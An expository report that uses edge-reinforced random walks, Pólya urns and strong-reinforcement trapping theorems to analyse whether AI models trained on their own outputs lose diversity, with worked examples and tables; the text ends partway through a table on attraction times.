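# Does edge reinforcement trap a learner in a local region of idea space? Reinforced random walks and the loss of diversity in AI systems trained on their own outputs

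## What is a reinforced random walk, and how does a model trained on its own outputs resemble one?

A reinforced random walk moves at random from point to point on a network and becomes more likely to repeat moves it has already made. Mathematicians have studied such walks since the 1980s, as part of a wider family of processes in which each outcome makes the same outcome more likely later. Training an AI system on its own outputs has a similar effect, because it raises the probability of whatever the system produced. This similarity raises the concern that the system could become confined to a small region of the ideas it could once reach. Assessing whether that concern is justified requires exact definitions of the walk, the training and "trapped", which has at least three meanings here.

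### The edge-reinforced random walk

The network is a graph, which consists of points, called vertices, and links, called edges, that each join two vertices. In a street map, for example, the junctions are vertices and the streets are edges. In an ordinary random walk, a walker at a vertex picks one of the edges there at random, follows it to the other end, and repeats this forever. Its earlier visits to a vertex don't affect which edge it picks there.

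According to Rolles (2019), in *Processes with reinforcement*, Persi Diaconis had the idea of giving a random walk a memory in 1986, when he was walking at random through the streets of Paris and kept going down the same ones. He and Don Coppersmith described the model in an unpublished manuscript. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, counts it as the first reinforced random walk in the literature. Othmer and Stevens proposed it as a simple model of gliding bacteria, which leave a trail of slime and prefer to move along existing slime.

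The formal rule, as Merkl and Rolles (2006), in *Linearly edge-reinforced random walks*, give it, starts by assigning every edge a positive weight. At each step the walker takes one of the edges at the current vertex, with probability proportional to its weight, and the weight of that edge then goes up by 1:

probability of taking edge e = (weight of e) ÷ (total weight of all edges at the current vertex)

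weight of e = initial weight of e + number of times the walker has crossed e

Crossings in both directions count. Edges elsewhere in the graph have no influence on the step.

Adding 1 to an edge's weight at each crossing is only one possible rule. *Reinforced random walk* (Kozma, 2012) defines the process for a general weight function W(k), where k is an edge's initial weight plus the number of times it has been crossed. Diaconis's rule is W(k) = k, called linear reinforcement because each crossing adds the same amount. A steeper choice would be W(k) = k². Suppose a vertex has two edges that both start at k = 1, and the walker has crossed one of them nine times and the other never. Under the linear rule, the weights are 10 and 1, so the walker at that vertex takes the familiar edge with probability 10/11, about 91%. Under the squared rule, the weights are 100 and 1, and the probability is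 100/101, about 99%.

A triangle is enough to show how the linear rule works. Its vertices are A, B and C, each edge starts with a weight of 1, and the walker starts at A. The table shows one possible path.

| Step | Walker at | Weights of the edges there | Probabilities | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB 1, AC 1 | to B 1/2, to C 1/2 | to B |
| 2 | B | AB 2, BC 1 | to A 2/3, to C 1/3 | to A |
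| 3 | A | AB 3, AC 1 | to B 3/4, to C 1/4 | to C |
| 4 | C | AC 2, BC 1 | to A 2/3, to B 1/3 | to B |
| 5 | B | AB 3, BC 2 | to A 3/5, to C 2/5 | to A |

The walker ends at A with weights of 4 on AB, 2 on AC and 2 on BC. AB and AC started with equal weights, but a fair coin toss at step 1 put AB ahead, and by step 3 the odds favoured it three to one. The walker then made a less likely move, and at a sixth step it would take AB with probability 4/6, down from 3/4. Each new crossing also changes the odds less than the one before, since adding 1 to a total weight of 200 has much less effect than adding 1 to a total of 2. It is therefore not obvious from the rule whether an early lead can shut out an edge for good, though a theorem has settled the question for finite graphs.

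### The Pólya urn

The simplest reinforced process is an urn model, which has no locations to move between. George Pólya introduced it in the 1920s, partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw from the urn leaves two balls of one colour and one of the other, so the second draw favours the larger colour by two to one. After the second draw, the urn holds four balls, of which one, two or three are red with probability 1/3 each. Kozma proves by induction that the possible numbers of red balls remain equally likely as the urn grows. In an urn of 100 balls, every number from 1 to 99 has probability 1/99, so an even split is no more likely than 99 red balls and one of the other colour.

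As the draws continue, the red share settles at a random value between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, all values are equally likely. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of this, and that researchers in several fields have rediscovered the phenomenon under their own names, such as "lock-in", the term economists mostly use.

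An urn is an edge-reinforced walk on a graph with a single vertex, where each colour is a loop, an edge that leaves the vertex and returns to it. *Bayesian analysis for reversible Markov chains* (Diaconis and Rolles, 2006) defines the walk so that crossing a loop adds 2 to its weight, because a loop stands for a trip out along an edge and back. If two loops each start with a weight of 2, dividing all weights by 2 gives Pólya's urn. Kozma gets the same urn from three vertices in a line, with the walker starting in the middle, because the walker always has to return along the edge it left on.

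The triangle is harder to reduce to urns because a walker can leave A along AB and return along AC, so events at B and C alter the odds at A. This problem doesn't arise on a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles. Merkl and Rolles place one urn at each vertex of the tree, and the draws from each urn are independent of the draws from the others.

### How a language model produces text and learns from it

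A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next word. After "all", the word "the" has probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Actual systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

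To produce the probabilities, a neural network first computes a score for each token, called its logit, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. The softmax formula then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Before the softmax, a user can divide all the logits by a number T, the sampling temperature. Course slides in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describe T as controlling the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

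Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse. It is zero when one output has all the probability, and for four possible outputs its maximum is 2 bits, when all are equally likely. The four words in the example have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. "All" rises from 0.44 to 0.58, "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02, and the entropy drops to 1.35 bits. The model itself is unchanged, so setting T back to 1 restores the old probabilities.

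Training changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers its behaviour depends on. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion of them. Engineers often call these numbers "weights", but here that word refers only to the weights of edges. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good responses, and makes the texts in that set more probable.

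In a self-training loop, the model generates data, developers train it on those data, and the new version generates the data for the next round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this as a recursive, self-consuming loop in which the training data increasingly reflect the model's earlier outputs.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a fair die that is rolled ten times, never lands on 2, and is then reweighted to match those rolls. The reweighted die can never land on 2. In ten rolls of a fair die, a given face fails to appear about 16% of the time, and at least one of the six faces is missing about 73% of the time.

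Developers can also select among the outputs before training on them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. The reward is often 1 or 0, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). For example, a problem in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook asks how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8. If a model makes eight attempts and two reach the right answer, 48, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts score 0.75 above average, and the other six score 0.25 below it. A policy gradient, the usual kind of training rule here, then changes the parameters to make sampled outputs with above-average reward more likely. If all eight attempts had failed, each would have scored the average, and a rule based on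 that comparison would not have reinforced any of them.

The "policy" in that name is a model's probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) defines it token by token, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

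Some methods don't use a checker. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies one in which the model answers the same question several times and training rewards every sample that agrees with the most frequent answer. The answer the model already favours tends to become more likely, whether or not it is correct.

### Stating the analogy

Hwang and colleagues connect their work to urn models, in which early fluctuations also decide which option comes to dominate. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews urn models that cover both reinforced walks and some machine learning problems. However, the full correspondence in the next table is this report's own comparison, not a published theorem.

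| Edge-reinforced walk | Model trained on its own outputs |
|---|---|
| Vertex | An idea, or a state reached in the course of reasoning |
| Edge | A possible transition from one such state to another |
| Weight of an edge, relative to the others at its vertex | Relative probability of that transition |
| Crossing an edge | Sampling an output that contains the transition |
| Increase in weight after a crossing | Training update after the output |

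The third row needs care because the walk's probabilities are proportional to its weights, while a softmax's are proportional to e raised to the power of the logit. An edge's weight therefore corresponds to that exponential, not to the logit itself. A training update that adds 0.1 to a logit raises the corresponding weight by about 10.5%, whatever the weight's size, whereas a crossing under linear reinforcement raises a weight of 10 by 10% and a weight of 100 by only 1%. A model's updates also need not have a fixed size, so one cannot assume that training is equivalent to linear reinforcement.

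The last two rows show further mismatches. The walk's edge weights change after every step, while a model usually produces a whole batch of outputs before an update. Every crossing in the walk adds weight, but RLVR leaves some outputs unreinforced and makes others less likely. Each crossing also changes the weight of only one edge, whereas a change to a network's parameters can alter the probabilities of outputs that nobody sampled.

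There is a larger difficulty with the first two rows. "Idea space" is a metaphor until its vertices and edges are defined, and they can be defined in more than one way. For a multiple-choice question, a single vertex with one loop for each answer is enough, which makes the model a kind of urn. For text in general, each vertex could be the exact text so far. The graph is then a tree, since adding different words to a text never leads back to the same text, and each new prompt or sample puts the walker back near the root. A third option is to group passages that express the same step of an argument into one vertex. This is closer to what people mean by ideas, but it requires a rule for deciding when two passages express the same step.

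The choice of vertices can change whether we conclude that a model has lost diversity. For example, a model might explain a theorem in a hundred wordings, drawing on four different proofs, before training, and use one fixed wording for each proof afterward. If the vertices are exact texts, the model has lost nearly all its diversity, but if they are proofs, it has lost none. The choice also determines whether the graph can grow, as it would have to in a walk meant to model innovation.

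### Three meanings of "trapped"

The strictest kind of trap is permanent trapping, in which the process uses only a limited set of edges or outputs from some time on. The die without a 2 is an example, because if every later die depends only on rolls of the one before, a 2 can never come up again. A process can also stay in a region forever without the probability of leaving ever being exactly zero, if that probability shrinks fast enough. This matters for neural networks because a softmax with finite logits gives every token a positive probability.

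Pólya's urn instead produces lasting skew, in which every option remains in use but the long-run shares settle at uneven values set by early chance. If the red share settles at 80%, for example, black balls keep turning up about once in every five draws, indefinitely. The urn and the die both feed their own samples back into later draws. They behave differently because the urn keeps every ball it has ever held, while the reweighted die carries over only the last ten rolls. Franchini makes a related distinction between dominance and permanent fixation. In some urns that reinforce one colour more than the other, the favoured colour takes over almost the whole urn, but additions of the other colour never stop.

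In practical confinement, which lies between the two, other options keep a positive probability, but it is too small for them to appear in any realistic number of samples. If a model gives a certain line of argument a probability of one in a billion, a million samples have only about a 0.1% chance of containing it.

The term "lock-in" can blur these cases. Economists often use it for something like the urn's lasting skew, whereas Hwang and colleagues say that a question has locked into an answer once that answer's probability reaches 95%. At that threshold, a group of eight samples still includes at least one different answer about a third of the time, so reaching it does not by itself show that the model is confined, let alone permanently trapped.

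Entropy is a poor guide to which case applies. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99 and the right one with probability 0.01. Its entropy is only 0.08 bits, close to the minimum of zero. A better measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This model's pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is 63%. If the right answer's probability were one in a billion, pass@100 would be only one in ten million, while entropy would fall by less than a tenth of a bit.

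## Does a linearly reinforced walk get trapped on a finite graph?

A linearly reinforced walk on a finite connected graph never gets permanently trapped. It crosses every edge infinitely often, and each edge's share of the crossings settles at a positive value. Chance determines these values, so the walk has a lasting skew toward some edges. The skew can be extreme, and when the initial weights are small, it sometimes confines the walk in practice to part of the graph.

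### Why the walker never abandons an edge

Rolles (2003), in *How edge-reinforced random walk arises naturally*, gives a short proof that the walker keeps using every edge. Take an edge e at a vertex u. Let a_e be the initial weight of e, and a_u the total initial weight of all edges at u. The total weight at u grows by 2 between one visit and the next, because the walker crosses one edge to leave and one to return. The weight of e never falls below a_e, so at the kth visit to u the walker takes e with a probability of at least

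a_e ÷ (a_u + 2k)

These lower bounds shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum over all k is infinite. By the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, a walker who visits u infinitely often takes e from there infinitely often. On a finite graph, the walker must visit at least one vertex infinitely often. The same then holds for its neighbours, for their neighbours, and so on through the whole graph.

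A walker can take a long time to use an edge for the first time. Suppose it starts at the centre of a star with two edges, each with an initial weight of 1 and leading to a dead end. The probability that the walker has never used the left edge is about 5.6% after 100 trips out and back, and still about 0.56% after 10,000.

A walker can cross an edge infinitely often while that edge's share of all crossings falls to zero. This would happen, for example, if the walker crossed the edge only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Ruling this out requires a special property of the linear rule.

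### Why the order of crossings doesn't matter

Kozma illustrates the property with two paths on the triangle, where every edge starts with a weight of 1. Both paths start at A, cross AB twice, and cross BC and AC once each.

| Path | Probabilities of the four steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, A, B | 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/4 | 1/36 |
| A, B, A, C, B | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/3 | 1/36 |

The individual steps have different probabilities, but the products are equal because reordering the crossings only rearranges the same numerators and denominators. Each numerator is the weight of an edge at the moment of crossing. An edge that starts at 1 contributes 1 at its first crossing, 2 at its second and so on, whenever those crossings happen. Each denominator is the total weight at a vertex, which rises by 2 from one visit to the next, whichever edges the walker uses.

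This property is called partial exchangeability. It means that the probability of a path depends only on where it starts and how often it crosses each edge. It fails under the squared rule, W(k) = k², where the first path has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/100 and the second has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/125. Rolles notes that it fails for every power of k except the first.

### An equivalent walk with frozen weights

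A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present position. A random walk on a graph with fixed edge weights is one example. Such a walk is called reversible because, in the long run, it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards.

In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that a process that keeps returning to its starting point is partially exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of Markov chains, meaning that it follows a single chain chosen at random at the start. Kozma outlines a proof that cuts the path into blocks, each running from one visit to the starting vertex to the next. Partial exchangeability implies that every ordering of the blocks is equally likely. By de Finetti's theorem, the blocks then behave like independent draws from a single distribution that was itself chosen at random. The result requires the process to keep returning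 to its start, and the reinforced walk does so on a finite graph because it crosses every edge infinitely often.

Rolles showed that the chains in this mixture are also reversible. For a cycle such as A, B, C, A, let Q be the probability that the selected chain, starting at A, goes round one way, and R the probability that it goes round the other way. Both depend on which chain is selected. Two laps one way, two laps the other way, and one lap each way have probabilities Q², R² and QR. All three routes cross the same edges equally often, so by partial exchangeability these probabilities have the same average, q. The average of (Q − R)² is therefore q − 2q + q = 0, so Q and R are always equal. By a known criterion, a chain for which this holds on every cycle is reversible.

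The reinforced walk therefore gives every path the same probability as a walk without reinforcement whose edge weights are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. These fixed weights are all positive, since a zero weight would contradict the proof that the walker uses every edge. By the law of large numbers, each edge's share of the crossings then converges to its share of the total fixed weight, which is above zero.

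The walk also stays random. Ding and Anantharam (2026) prove in *An Information-theoretic Analysis of Edge-reinforced Random Walks* that its entropy rate, the long-run average of new randomness per step, equals the average entropy rate of the frozen walks. This average is positive on any graph where at least one vertex has more than one edge.

### What the long-run shares look like

The limit theorem gives the exact distribution of the final shares. Merkl and Rolles credit its discovery to Don Coppersmith and Diaconis. Michael Keane and Silke Rolles independently found a proof and published it in *Edge-reinforced random walks on finite graphs* (2000). Specialists call the result the "magic formula". Merkl, Öry and Rolles gave another proof in *The ‘magic formula’ for linearly edge-reinforced random walks* (2008).

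Let x_e be the limiting share of edge e, so that the shares of all edges add up to 1. For a vertex v, let x_v be the sum of the shares of the edges at v, and a_v the sum of their initial weights. The walker starts at vertex s. The probability density of the shares is then

density = (1/Z) × N ÷ D × √S

N = product over all edges e of x_e^(a_e − 1)

D = x_s^(a_s/2) × product over all other vertices v of x_v^((a_v + 1)/2)

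S = sum, over all spanning trees, of the product of x_e over the edges of the tree

The initial weights have their effect through N. When a_e is large, N is tiny wherever x_e is close to zero, so an edge with a large initial weight rarely ends with a very small share. When a_e is below 1, the factor in N for that edge instead grows without limit as x_e approaches zero.

D adjusts for the vertices, because a walker at v takes edge e with probability x_e/x_v, where x_v is the total over the edges at v. The starting vertex has a slightly different exponent because the walker begins there without crossing an edge to reach it.

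S is a sum with one product for each spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a cycle. The triangle has three spanning trees, one for each pair of edges, so its S is the sum of three products. Kozma calls S the most problematic term, because it makes the share of each edge depend on edges far away. Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

On the triangle with initial weights of 1, N equals 1 and the other terms make the density higher for uneven outcomes. When AB has 98% of the crossings and the other two edges have 1% each, the density is about 17 times its value at an even three-way split.

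### Two edges, and the effect of the initial weights

Take a star with two edges, each with a starting weight of 1, and let x be the left edge's limiting share. N is 1, and x_s is also 1 because both edges meet at the centre. The two outer vertices contribute factors of x and 1 − x, so D is x(1 − x). The only spanning tree is the whole star, so S is also x(1 − x). The density is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ √(x(1 − x)), which is lowest at an even split and rises steeply as x approaches 0 or 1.

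This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) law. A Beta(α, β) law is a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 with density proportional to x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1). The urn gives the same law. Pemantle gives the theorem that if an urn starts with a red balls and b black balls and gains one ball per draw, its limiting red share has a Beta(a, b) law. On the star, each trip out and back adds 2 to an edge, so dividing all weights by 2 gives an urn that starts with half a ball of each colour and gains one ball per draw.

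We can check the frozen-weight description on the first two trips. The reinforced walker goes left both times with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the walker instead went left with a fixed probability x, drawn once from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, the probability of going left both times would be the average of x², which is also 3/8.

Under this law, one of the two edges ends up with over 90% of the traffic in about 41% of runs. The table shows that other initial weights give very different results. Its last column is the average entropy of the walker's choice at the centre under the frozen weights. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

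| Initial weight of each edge | Law of the limiting share | Runs where one edge gets over 90% | Runs where one edge gets over 99% | Average entropy per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 81% | 64% | 0.19 bits |
| 1 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 41% | 13% | 0.56 bits |
| 2 | Beta(1, 1) | 20% | 2% | 0.72 bits |
| 20 | Beta(10, 10) | 0.0008% | practically none | 0.96 bits |

The first trip explains most of the difference. It raises a weight of 0.2 to 2.2, so the walker repeats its first choice with probability 2.2/2.4, or 92%. It raises a weight of 20 only to 22, which makes the probability 22/42, or 52%. Only the size of the reinforcement relative to the initial weight matters, since multiplying both by the same number changes nothing. Diaconis and Rolles describe how, on any finite graph, the process approaches the ordinary random walk with equal weights as the initial weights become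 very large.

Small initial weights can also confine the walk in practice. With initial weights of 0.2, one edge ends with a share below one in a billion in about 13% of runs, and a million further trips would then almost certainly miss it. With initial weights of 1, this happens in only about 0.004% of runs. The theorem that every edge keeps a positive share still holds in all these cases, but it doesn't ensure that a rare option will turn up within a realistic number of trips.

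On larger graphs, small initial weights concentrate the traffic around the starting point. Suppose every edge starts at 0.01 and the walker enters a new vertex with three edges. The edge it arrived by now weighs 1.01 and the other two weigh 0.01 each, so the walker turns back with probability 1.01/1.03, or 98%. It will typically go back and forth many times before trying either of the others, which means that its edge of arrival has a much larger frozen weight than they do. The same thing happens at each new vertex further out. Kozma, with Omer Angel and Nicholas Crawford, used this argument to prove that frozen weights typically shrink exponentially with distance from the start if the initial weights are equal and small enough for the number of edges per vertex. This is the closest result to trapping in a local region for linear reinforcement on a finite graph.

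### Independent urns on a tree

On a tree, the analysis reduces to the independent urns mentioned earlier, one at each vertex, with a colour for each edge there. A walker who leaves a vertex along an edge can return only along that edge, so each draw adds two balls of the colour drawn.

The frozen probabilities at each vertex follow a Dirichlet law, which extends the Beta law to more than two options. Diaconis and Rolles give its parameters. At the starting vertex, each edge has parameter a_e/2. At any other vertex, the onward edges also have a_e/2, but the edge leading back towards the start has (a_e + 1)/2 because the walker must cross it once to get there. With initial weights of 1, a vertex with one edge back and two edges onward has parameters 1, 1/2 and 1/2. On average, a walker following the frozen probabilities turns back from that vertex half the time and takes each onward edge a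 quarter of the time.

With independent urns, skew compounds along a path. Suppose a path has ten successive two-way choices, each with its own frozen probability drawn from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) law. Two separate passes agree at any one choice with an average probability of 3/4, so they agree at all ten with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%. With ten fair coin tosses, the figure would be 0.1%. If texts form a tree, with one vertex for each partial text, then moderate skew at each word could likewise make whole passages much more repetitive. This inference from the urns has not been tested here on a language model.

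### Reinforcement as learning from data

The same mathematics describes a statistician learning from observations. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads, and the statistician initially considers all values equally likely. After 7 heads and 3 tails, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 8/12 for heads on the next toss. If a Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, then after 7 red draws and 3 black ones the next draw is red with the same probability, because 8 of the 12 balls are red.

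Diaconis and Rolles extend this to graphs. A statistician observes a reversible Markov chain with unknown edge weights and uses the density from the limit theorem as a prior, the distribution that expresses beliefs before seeing data. After the statistician observes a path, the updated distribution has the same form, with the number of crossings of each edge added to its initial weight and the current vertex in place of the starting one. The predicted probabilities for the next step are then exactly those of the reinforced walk. Initial weights act as imaginary earlier observations, so the larger they are, the less each new crossing changes the predictions.

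They tested the method on 3,370 letters of DNA from a human immune gene. The data favoured a reversible chain over independent letters by a factor of about 10^38, but favoured an unrestricted Markov chain over a reversible one by a factor of about 190,000.

The statistician's data come from a coin or a gene that exists independently of any prediction, so more data bring the predictions closer to the truth. The walker, however, draws each new observation from its own current predictions. On the star, suppose the weights are 3 and 1, so that the heavier edge has a share of 75%. After the next trip, its share will be 5/6 with probability 3/4 or 1/2 with probability 1/4, which still averages 75%. The expected share after each trip always equals the current share, but the final share becomes more predictable as trips accumulate. Once the weights reach 159 and 41, after 99 trips, the final share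 of the heavier edge has a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. After a hundred times as many trips with a similar split, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points.

In the frozen-weight description, this growing certainty is the discovery of a value that was there from the start. But no such value existed in the reinforced walk, and a different run would have led to equal certainty about another one. A learner that treated its own samples as evidence would likewise become more confident without learning anything. Ding and Anantharam give an upper bound on how much information a path contains about the frozen weights, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the triangle, the bound is about 50 bits after a thousand steps and about 100 bits after a million.

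These results depend heavily on the linear rule. Rolles considered walks in which the next step depends only on the current vertex, how often the walker has visited it, and how often the walker has crossed each edge there. She assumed that every path has positive probability, that the graph stays connected when any one edge is removed, and that no vertex has exactly two edges. Under these assumptions, she proved that a partially exchangeable walk of this kind must be either linearly reinforced or not reinforced at all, except possibly during the first two visits to a vertex. A walk whose weights grow differently therefore generally has no frozen-weight description, and strong reinforcement does trap the walk permanently.

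A linearly reinforced walk is no longer a mixture of Markov chains once a second walker shares its edge weights. *Interacting Edge-Reinforced Random Walks* (Gantert, Michel and Reis, 2023) studies several walkers who share one set of weights, a setting loosely comparable to several copies of a model contributing to the same training run. For two walkers who take turns on the star with two edges, it still proves that the left edge's share of the weight converges to a random limit, and that this limit has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. When chance decides which walker moves, it proves that the share converges, but not that the limit avoids 0 and 1.

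## How strong must reinforcement be to trap a walk for good?

An edge-reinforced walk can get stuck on a single edge for good only if its weights grow fast enough that the sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + … is finite. Mathematicians call this strong reinforcement. Linear reinforcement narrowly falls short because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, although its first million terms add up to only about 14.4. With W(k) = k², the sum is π²/6, or about 1.64. More generally, if W(k) = k^ρ, the sum is finite exactly when ρ is above 1.

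### Rubin's race between clocks

The test is easiest to understand in an urn with red and black balls, where a colour with k balls has weight W(k). Herman Rubin's construction turns the draws into a race between two clocks, one for each colour. A clock rings whenever its colour gains a ball. While a colour has k balls, the wait for its next ring is exponentially distributed with mean 1/W(k).

Limic and Tarrès (2007), in *What is the difference between a square and a triangle?*, explain why the race reproduces the original process. If two exponential waits have means 1/a and 1/b, the first ends sooner with probability a/(a + b). With three red balls, one black ball and squared weights, red therefore rings next with probability 9/10, the same as in the urn. Exponential waits are also memoryless, which means that however long a clock has been running, the remaining wait has the same distribution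 as a fresh one. So after red rings, black's clock can carry on, and the probabilities for the next ring still match those of the urn.

Each clock now runs on its own, and the average time red needs to ring infinitely many times is the sum of 1/W(k) from its starting count onwards. If that sum is finite, both clocks ring infinitely many times in a finite time. The two finishing times are independent and have continuous distributions, so a tie has probability zero. When red finishes first, black has rung only finitely many times by then. All of the urn's infinitely many draws have already happened, so black never gets another ball.

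If the sum is infinite, each clock needs an infinite time with probability 1. Neither colour finishes, and both keep turning up forever.

*Vertex reinforced branching random walks and generalized time-dependent Polya urns* (2026) extends Rubin's construction to urns where several draws use the same weights before the counts change. This is closer to training a model on batches of its outputs.

### An urn with squared weights

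If W(k) = k² and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw is red with probability 1/2. As long as every draw has been red, the probability that the next is red rises to 4/5, then 9/10, 16/17 and so on. The probability that every draw is red is the infinite product of j²/(j² + 1), which equals π/sinh(π), or about 0.27. Black has the same chance, so in about 54% of runs every draw is the same colour.

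Under linear weights, the corresponding factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The probability that the first n draws are all red is their product, 1/(n + 1). This is about 1% for 100 draws and shrinks to zero as n grows, so the probability that every draw is red is zero.

Drawing in batches weakens the early advantage. If the squared weights change only after every ten draws, each of the first ten is equally likely to be either color, and the probability that red wins every draw falls from 27% to about 0.08%. That probability is still above zero, so permanent trapping remains possible.

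The losing colour can also win some draws before it disappears. Rubin's clocks give the exact probabilities for the original urn without batches:

| Draws the losing colour ever wins | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| One | 17% |
| Two | 8% |
| Three or more | 21% |

Cotar and Limic (2009), in *Attraction Time for Strongly Reinforced Walks*, prove that the probability of the loser ending with exactly m balls is of order 1/W(m). With squared weights, this probability falls as 1/m², which is slow enough to make the loser's average final count infinite, even though the loser ends with more than 100 balls in only about 0.8% of runs.

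The steepness of W determines whether a lead tends to shrink, persist or grow. Suppose red has 60% of the balls in a large urn. With W(k) = √k, red wins the next draw with probability 55%, so its share tends to move back towards a half. With linear weights the probability is 60%, the same as its current share. With squared weights it is 69%, so its share tends to grow. Franchini describes the long-run outcome as coexistence when reinforcement is weaker than linear and monopoly when it is stronger.

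The option with steeper reinforcement does not always win. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) studies urns whose colours have different weight functions, including cases in which either colour can become the permanent winner. For example, let red have W(k) = k³ and black W(k) = k², with one ball of each. Red wins every draw with probability 41%. Black still wins every draw with probability 27%, as before, because red's steeper function gives it no advantage until it wins a draw. If red stood for a better idea, that idea might never be tried.

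### From the urn to the attracting edge

On a graph, a trapped walker goes back and forth forever along a single edge, called the attracting edge. On the triangle with squared weights and initial weights of 1, the walker faces the same probabilities as the urn (1/2, 4/5, 9/10 and so on) while it remains on its first edge. It therefore never leaves that edge in 54% of runs.

Proving that some edge must eventually trap the walker is harder. Burgess Davis did so in 1990 for the integer line, where each whole number is a vertex with edges to the numbers on either side. According to Limic's *Attracting Edge Property for a Class of Reinforced Random Walks*, Davis showed that if W never decreases and the sum of 1/W(k) is infinite, the walker visits every vertex infinitely often. If the sum is finite, the walker eventually visits only two neighbouring vertices.

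Thomas Sellke then extended the trapping result to grids in any number of dimensions. His method also works on other graphs if every cycle has an even number of edges and the number of edges per vertex is bounded.

The square ABCD shows why even cycles are manageable. Give each edge a Rubin clock that runs only while the walker is at one of that edge's ends. Wherever the walker stands, it is at an end of either AB or CD, but never both, and the same is true of BC and DA. If the walker crossed all four edges infinitely often, every clock would run through its full finite time. The duration of the whole walk would then be

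time on AB + time on CD = time on BC + time on DA

The two sides are independent and have continuous distributions, so they are equal with probability zero. The walk must therefore eventually stop using at least one edge. A similar comparison at a single vertex rules out a walk that keeps using two or three edges of the square.

On a triangle, the walker is always at an end of two of the three edges, so the three clock times add up to twice the duration of the walk. There is no second sum to compare with this one. Sellke conjectured that a strongly reinforced walk on a triangle also ends on one edge, and fully resolving the problem took more than two decades.

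Vlada Limic made the first major advance in 2003, when she proved that an attracting edge exists for every W(k) = k^ρ with ρ above 1, on any graph with a limit on the number of edges per vertex. In 2007, she and Pierre Tarrès extended the result to every strong weight function that never decreases. Codina Cotar and Debleena Thacker later removed the requirement that the function never decrease, which settled Sellke's conjecture for irregular weight functions too.

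The theorem still requires a limit on the number of edges per vertex and an upper limit on the initial weights. Cotar and Limic note that without the limit on edges, a strongly reinforced walk on some trees may keep reaching new vertices forever. If a vertex has enough untouched edges, their combined weight can exceed that of even a very heavy edge.

An infinite sum of 1/W(k) always rules out an attracting edge, but if the weights are irregular, the walker can still remain in a finite region. Cotar and Limic cite examples by Sellke on the integer line in which the sum is finite over even k and infinite over odd k, yet the walker visits only finitely many vertices. Because the line is a tree, a walker that leaves a vertex can return only along the same edge. Whenever it is back on the side from which it first crossed that edge, it has crossed the edge an even number of times, so half of the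 weight function's values for that edge never affect the choice there.

The theorem also concerns a single walk. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) considers two urns. Each draw depends on the combined contents of both urns with probability p, and otherwise only on the urn's own contents. If p is zero, the urns are independent, and a different colour can win in each. With power weights, a small amount of sharing does not guarantee a common winner. Earlier work that the paper cites established this by disproving a conjecture that any p above zero would be enough. By analogy, two models that train mostly on their own outputs and occasionally on a common pool could each narrow without converging on the same answer.

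### How long attraction takes

The attraction time is the point after which the walker uses only its final edge. For W(k) = k^ρ on two edges, Cotar and Limic prove that the probability that this takes more than n steps is, up to constant factors,

1 ÷ n^((ρ − 1)²/ρ)

A rough calculation for squared weights explains the exponent. Suppose the winner has about n crossings and the loser has m. The chance that the loser is crossed next is about m²/n², and the sum of these chances over all later steps is about m²/n. The loser is therefore quite likely to be crossed again if m is around √n. The loser reaches √n crossings with probability of order 1/√n, so the probability that attraction takes more than n steps is of the same order.

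| ρ | Exponent of n | Fall in the probability when n becomes a million times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.009 | by about 12% |
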